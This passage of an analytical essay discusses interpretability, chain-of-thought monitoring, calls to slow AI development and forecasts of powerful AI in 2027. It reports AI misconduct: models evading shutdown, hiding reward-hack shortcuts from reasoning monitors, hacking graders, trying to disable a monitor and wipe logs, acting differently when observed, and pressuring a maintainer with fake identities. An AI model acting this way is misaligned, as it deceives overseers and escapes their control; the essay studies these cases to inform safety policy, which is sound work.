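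The compression argument makes a convincing case that a paragraph cannot completely explain a model, but a diagnosis can be much shorter than a complete explanation. For example, a tool could answer the yes-or-no question of whether a model believes what it has just said without explaining how the model writes poetry. The argument is stronger against Amodei's later hope of predicting how a model will behave in situations nobody can test, because such predictions may depend on details that a summary leaves out.

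Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to keep looking inside models. They favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change properties such as honesty. Linear probes work in much the same way, so the success of probes in Google DeepMind's experiment supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against the mechanistic approach, but it is also a success for interpretability in the broad sense. The two also note that a real MRI scan shows which brain areas are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron, so an "MRI for AI" may not need reverse engineering.

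In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), a researcher at Stanford, answers the claim that understanding AI is impossible by comparing AI with biology. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. He also disputes the claim that analysis never improves models. For example, researchers who studied how models keep track of word order found better ways to track it, which helped later models handle much longer texts.

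The interpretability company Goodfire takes a similar line in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. It stresses that interpretability researchers, unlike biologists, can record everything inside the system they study and repeat any experiment as often as they like. The results so far suggest that models contain structure researchers can find. For example, researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the internal activity of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Goodfire also guesses that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in 2025, so a poor record so far may partly reflect how few people had tried. Goodfire sells interpretability work and admits that success is not guaranteed.

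Perfect access is an advantage, but it may not remove the main obstacle. Researchers also had complete access in the synthetic test, and their autoencoders still found only 9% of the features. The field's small size is a better reason for optimism, particularly about untried methods. It is less reassuring about the next year or two, since new researchers need time to produce results.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users excessively. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysing circuits or features played no part, and Potts says he still has no success story to point to. Goodfire is more hopeful. It argues that OpenAI's expert testers, who had felt before the release that something was off, might have been able to diagnose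 the problem with good interpretability tools.

The record has improved a little since then, because Anthropic learned something important from Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that the model's answers had concealed. But Potts's advice is still close to Nanda's. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

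### Reading the chain of thought

For the next few years, the main substitute for reading a model's activations is reading its chain of thought. A second AI model can read it and flag anything suspicious. This method costs little to run, and people can check the evidence for themselves. Nanda suggests that it may work best on difficult tasks, because a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down intermediate steps, including those of any plan too complicated to carry out without notes.

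*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that what looked like self-preservation was confusion over conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need a more elaborate tool.

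The weakness of the method is that training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of scoring well on a task without doing it properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

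A monitor that relied on such mentions could therefore have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts as before, while the number it mentioned had fallen by only about 10%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen words about cheating disappear and might have thought the penalty was working.

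This was a single small run, but Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Amodei warned that training models against interpretability tools carries the same danger.

Developers can reduce the danger by not penalising what models write in their reasoning, but the Argon result shows that they can penalise it by accident. A capable model might also hide its reasoning without any such training. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi summarises Google's findings that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive to, but gets worse at hard tasks when it does. That supports Nanda's idea that difficult work forces a model to write things down. But this protection weakens as models improve,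 because they need to write things down for fewer tasks.

Companies may also fail to notice how well their models can control what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew how good it was at release because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

Future models may not reason in words. Developers could let them pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next, which might be more efficient but would leave no text for a monitor to read. To follow the reasoning, developers would need to interpret the numbers, which would again require tools that may not be ready.

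## The view that AI development itself must slow down

Better tools could help interpretability mature before very powerful AI arrives, and so could delaying the AI. Amodei ruled out a delay in April 2025, but by September 2026 he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

### Can anyone stop the bus?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that perhaps the most important lesson of his decade in the field was that AI progress is "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop". He then turned to what people could still change. But those forces consist largely of decisions by companies and governments, including Anthropic, which Amodei runs. People who want AI to slow down are asking for different decisions, so telling them that progress can't be stopped assumes the point in dispute.

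The claim that AI development can't be stopped is much more plausible about a single company. If Anthropic had stopped in 2025, its rivals would probably have carried on. But all the companies together, or a government with power over them, might still have been able to stop development. Amodei himself proposed export controls on chips to slow AI development in China, which suggests that governments can affect its pace.

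The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) made a similar complaint about *The Adolescence of Technology* in early 2026. He thought Amodei had essentially affirmed a commitment to racing and had ruled out doing much about it because others would go ahead regardless.

A company that expects interpretability to give it a reliable way to check its models by the time it needs one can use that expectation to justify racing ahead now. If the tools are late, the company will have very powerful AI, rivals close behind and no good way to check what it has built. In 2025 Amodei explained how to develop the tools sooner, but apart from using up some of the lead over China, he did not propose that anyone wait for them. This is an objection to relying on interpretability, and it does not weaken the case for doing the research.

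### How Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026 Amodei still warned against "doomerism", complaining that some of the loudest voices on AI risk in 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He was also wary of regulation, according to Infobae's *Las cambiantes explicaciones sobre la IA del director ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), but by June he was "grateful" when the Trump administration asked companies to submit new models voluntarily for approval. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace the frontier". The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not yet ask for a slowdown.

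Amodei asked for a slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

His other reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents also sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. They did little economic damage, which Amodei attributed to their limited abilities. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que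 renunció* (2026) reports that he blamed similar but milder incidents at Anthropic partly on imperfect filtering of broken training environments.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once. The evaluators would have desks, badges and laptops, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.
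2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, including a narrow waiver from US antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would start with narrow ones, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

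The evaluators were the only step Anthropic could take alone, and they do not slow development by themselves. Infobae objected that Anthropic had committed to being watched while it kept training at a competitive pace. That was a fair description in September. But other companies are unlikely to trust a promise to slow down unless somebody can check it, so starting with the evaluators makes sense if the other steps follow.

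Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that people now needed to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down enough" to do it safely. He still opposed stopping or pausing, because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks it can be safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely.

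### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, models were too weak to deceive anyone significantly or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026, he considered the models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight.

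An experiment Anthropic published that September supports him. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes how researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, then gave it a hard mathematical proof to write while a monitor watched for a specific cheat. When the model could not finish honestly, it tried to shut down the monitor and wipe the log. It tried to get around its restrictions in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under a more aggressive one. The model the researchers started from did so in 0% and 2%. Nobody could have learned this from a 2023 model, which could not have attempted most of it.

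Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and if developers used that time for alignment. He suggested they could run their operations better, for example by improving monitoring and cleaning up training environments, and improve alignment training. They could also advance interpretability, which Ball says Amodei compared to an fMRI scan of an AI's brain, and build a wider range of tests, since more capable models are better at seeming aligned while hiding problems. Amodei admitted that researchers still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models.

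In 2025 Amodei wanted interpretability research to speed up because he thought AI development could not be slowed. He now wants AI development to slow down, and interpretability is only one of the things that would benefit. His case for a slowdown could therefore hold even if Nanda is right that interpretability tools will never be highly reliable.

His own estimates imply a shortfall of two to eight years, so an extra year or two would close it only in the best case. If American companies slow down without China, they also use up their security buffer of one or two years, so the extra time cannot be added to that buffer.

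Extra time also does little good if developers cannot tell whether they have used it well. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

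The best argument for pursuing interpretability and a slowdown together is that, without better ways to check a model, a company may end a pause knowing little more about the model's safety than it did at the start.

### The waiting period and the training delay

In Part 2, Amodei outlined a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

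Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Interpretability benefits from the added staff only to the extent that it falls under alignment.

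The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, put these measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one model six weeks late | Anthropic is doing it | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
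| Waiting 14 days with each new model | Anthropic is trying it | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days with each new model | Amodei proposes it as law | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods during the six weeks, with help from the models they already have, and use whatever they find in the later run. They lose only six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made research 6% faster, for example, the loss is 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the real delay is slightly longer than the forecasting model's estimate.

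The waiting period does more because it applies to every generation of models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

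How far the wait sets researchers back depends on how fast AI is improving. If AI help doubles the speed of research every six months, researchers who must use a model that is 60 days older work at about 80% of the speed they would otherwise reach. If the speed doubles every two months, the figure is about half. The wait therefore slows research most when progress is fastest, which fits Amodei's comparison of it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

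These estimates come from one model and are very uncertain. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumptions that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Even so, four or five months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

The waiting period also gives interpretability researchers a head start with each new model, a benefit not counted in the delay figures. Anthropic exempts safety work, so for two weeks its newest model can help with interpretability but not with making models more capable. A 60-day rule would extend that head start to two months, which could help interpretability catch up even if the rule didn't delay very powerful AI.

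### Is it far too little?

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, he accused Amodei of wanting to slow down to 50 when the only sensible thing was to stop. After the second, he decided that he should have said 85 (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). If AI needs six more generations to escape human control, and nothing improves during the waits, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Häggström considers both assumptions optimistic, and the 37-day figure that Gould and Bostock found suggests that he is right about at least one of them.

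Amodei defends six weeks as substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. But if the pretraining delay sets back Anthropic's capabilities by only two or three days, its technical lead shrinks by only that much. Anthropic may still lose six weeks of selling a better product, which would be a real sacrifice but would give interpretability researchers very little extra time.

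Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but rejects the theory behind it. Amodei believes that when a leading company adopts responsible practices, its rivals follow in a "race to the top", and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies that this would be true only if careful operations and moderate caution were enough. He considers the standard Anthropic is setting "woefully inadequate" and says it encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence too.

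Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also called for a pause in November 2026, until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

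A stop by one company is harder to defend than an agreed pause. The writer Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for the view that companies should stop building and employees should quit regardless of what their rivals do. He opposes SURA and argues, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. He thinks much then depends on whether the people building superintelligence care about alignment, and SURA would remove the ones who do.

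Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come without one, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable unilateral action to improve the odds even without a pause. He also argues that resignations attract attention, that racing uses up valuable time and that helping to build something that might kill everyone is wrong. Häggström agrees, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, without waiting for its competitors.

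Much of this disagreement comes down to how hard alignment is. Alexander thinks a really good version of the fallback plan, which involves no global pause, has a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the debate, found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution from one side with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Alexander is right, a few months of delay may help a lot and a unilateral stop could do harm, whereas if Habryka is right, neither 14 days nor 90 would be nearly enough. Reliable interpretability would help settle this by showing whether today's alignment methods work, but the companies have to choose their speed before they have it.

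### Is it self-serving?

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Part 2 appeared. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the essay turned a pause outsiders could not verify into good publicity. Only Anthropic knew when pretraining was originally due to start, and only Anthropic will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. Meanwhile, it released new models in September and November. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

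Anthropic had weakened earlier promises too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risks were under control.

Some evidence supports the other side. Even Tech Trenches believes that something really was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei says the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges Amodei mostly honest and points out that he was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it.

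Anthropic's motives matter here mainly because the public has to take so much on trust. They don't affect whether recursive self-improvement is dangerous or whether an extra year would help, but they are a good reason not to let Anthropic be the only judge of whether it has kept its word. Outside evaluators could check the start of a training run fairly easily. The 14-day rule would be harder to check, since Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and research on a model's internals may also help make the model more capable.

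### Will governments allow it?

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the September essay. The US and Chinese governments, whose cooperation matters most, did not. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

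That is a serious obstacle to the AI Futures Project's preferred solution. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the group imagines the United States and China jointly regulating AI and pausing frontier research for a couple of years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, calls the agreement with China its linchpin. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed for the good of humanity.

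The governments had nevertheless taken small steps by the end of November. In Part 2, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and said that a White House accord on superintelligence had advocated measures similar to his embedded evaluators. Public opinion may also push American politicians to do more, since Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. But limiting the speed of AI development would take much more than a hotline, because each country would have to verify the limit inside the other's data centres.

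The United States could also slow down without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from American models and methods, so they would also slow down somewhat if American companies did. If the United States limited computing power or the use of AI in research, it would probably lose much of its lead, but not all of it. On that estimate, the United States could impose something like Amodei's waiting period alone, but a pause of several years would still depend on China.

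## Whether very powerful AI is arriving in 2026 or 2027

How much a slowdown could achieve depends on how close very powerful AI is. In April 2025 Amodei thought it could arrive "as soon as 2026 or 2027". As of early December 2026, no publicly known system meets his full definition, and one will almost certainly not arrive in the less than four weeks left this year. Arrival in 2027 is a real possibility, though most of the evidence for it is indirect.

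### The definition, condition by condition

Current systems come closest to Amodei's definition in number of copies, speed and teamwork. The definition requires that the computing power used to train a model be enough to run millions of copies of it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Suppose training takes 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, and running the model takes 200 billion operations per word fragment. The same chips could then produce up to 58 million fragments a second, enough for about 1.2 million copies writing at 15 times the speed of speech. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, so the real number is probably several times lower, but the condition is roughly met or soon will be.

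Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contest ran for weeks to months. The contestants probably weren't working on it full time, so the comparison may overstate the system's speed advantage, but a tenfold advantage is plausible. The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed that copies can work together, though on a task nobody had given them.

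Models have been able to operate laboratory equipment in a basic way since at least 2023. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot and had it plan and run chemical reactions. That is a long way from running a whole laboratory, so this condition is only partly met.

Amodei's definition also covers using everything a remote worker uses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. An agent that can do this can clearly handle accounts, websites and correspondence, but this doesn't show that it handles them better than the most capable humans, as the definition requires.

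Autonomy is easier to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete with a given probability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for February and March 2026. The best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, but only about 1.5 hours at 80%. METR thought the companies' internal models probably had horizons of 16 hours or more at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that agents could complete some software tasks that would take people weeks.

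Models therefore often complete day-long software tasks and sometimes complete week-long ones. But an employee who got day-and-a-half tasks right half the time would need close supervision. METR also found that on tasks longer than eight hours, the model had gamed the test in at least 16% of the runs scored as successes.

The hardest condition to judge is whether AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The case is strong in mathematics. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures of analysis, and OpenAI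 had a computer-checked version a day later.

Models do less well at ordinary research. In November Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the staff standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

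Epoch's staff are good researchers, but few people would compare them to a "country of geniuses", so a system that does worse than them on every task does not meet the definition, even if it proves many theorems. Models probably do better at proofs because a computer can check them, which lets a model train on millions of attempts. Nobody can automatically grade a judgement about which finding matters. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years. His one fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars.

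This weakness may not last. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These are only coding tasks, but vague instructions are also a large part of what makes ordinary work difficult.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

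How soon models could meet the remaining conditions depends on how fast they are improving. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, headcounts and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

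METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and its team did not fully agree.

Part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

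With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible explanations METR considered are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities and that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates an earlier industry-wide acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline begins. If Anthropic was slow to benefit from that acceleration, some of the later doubling may be Anthropic catching up.

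Outsiders who look only at released models will tend to underestimate how much AI progress has sped up. As thezvi points out, someone with only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of newer internal models make that much harder to believe.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress within 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it got more data.

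Readers can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

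In August, Anthropic came closer to understating its progress than exaggerating it, though a company about to sell shares might want to exaggerate. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

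The arrival date depends heavily on where the speedup falls between 1.3 and 3 times. Suppose very powerful AI needed two more years of progress at the old pace from December 2026. It would arrive in the middle of 2028 at 1.3 times that pace, in December 2027 at twice the pace, and in August 2027 at three times. If the pace keeps rising, all three dates move earlier. But nobody knows whether two years is the right figure, and the benchmarks can't settle it because they measure well-specified tasks, while the unmet conditions mostly concern tasks that aren't well specified.

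### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI published a different measure called pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment that came next, then averaging the results. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

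In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that this number is central to understanding progress in AI because later training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining has created. On OpenAI's test set of its own code, GPT-3.5 scored 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. After OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions began to arrive one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He thinks many similar advances in pretraining itself could come in quick succession "as soon as 2027".

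*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

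The lasting change is probably less than sevenfold. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary research progress at once. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. If gw is right, the average over the whole period may be a better guide than either line. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the 0.76 model in 2026, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or just under 0.06 a year. At that rate OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about a year, which is still in 2027 or close to it.

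Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures and released Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In his comparison of three OpenAI models, quoted by IT之家, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

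thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a useful conclusion from the same pattern. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of its progress in those years came from the second stage. Pretraining is now improving again as well. That is a good reason to expect 2027 to bring more progress than 2025 did, even though no one can convert a loss of 0.70 into a list of jobs the model could do.

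### What forecasters and companies expect

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. All the update's authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This standard requires a wider intellectual range than Amodei's, which covers only most relevant fields. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so their forecast and METR's report are not independent reasons to expect very powerful AI soon.

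Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that "it is plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. This is a weaker claim than it may sound, because "plausible" could mean a one-in-ten chance. Dramatic acceleration also requires much less than full automation, so the prediction could largely come true without anything resembling a country of geniuses. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic already appears to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI research.

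OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI could beat it, but it suggests that even people with access to the strongest models do not all treat 2027 as settled.

On this evidence, a 50% chance that AI will meet Amodei's definition by the end of 2027 seems defensible. A much higher estimate would require confidence that models will soon handle open-ended work as well as they handle proofs, and a much lower one would require a reason to expect the recent acceleration to fade.

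### Does slow adoption move the deadline?

Some critics think measures of this kind are a poor guide to performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark right or wrong, and so leave out the messier parts of a job. He compares the forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google, which show models reliably completing much shorter tasks than forecast. Between June and October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's models could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Epoch's staff test supports his argument. The argument is weaker for Anthropic, which had not released comparable data.

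In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will determine when the effects arrive. They see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

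Amodei accepts part of this. He told Patel that a large company has to put a new tool through legal, security and compliance checks, and may adopt it many months after a startup does. He expects adoption to be faster than for any earlier technology, but not instant.

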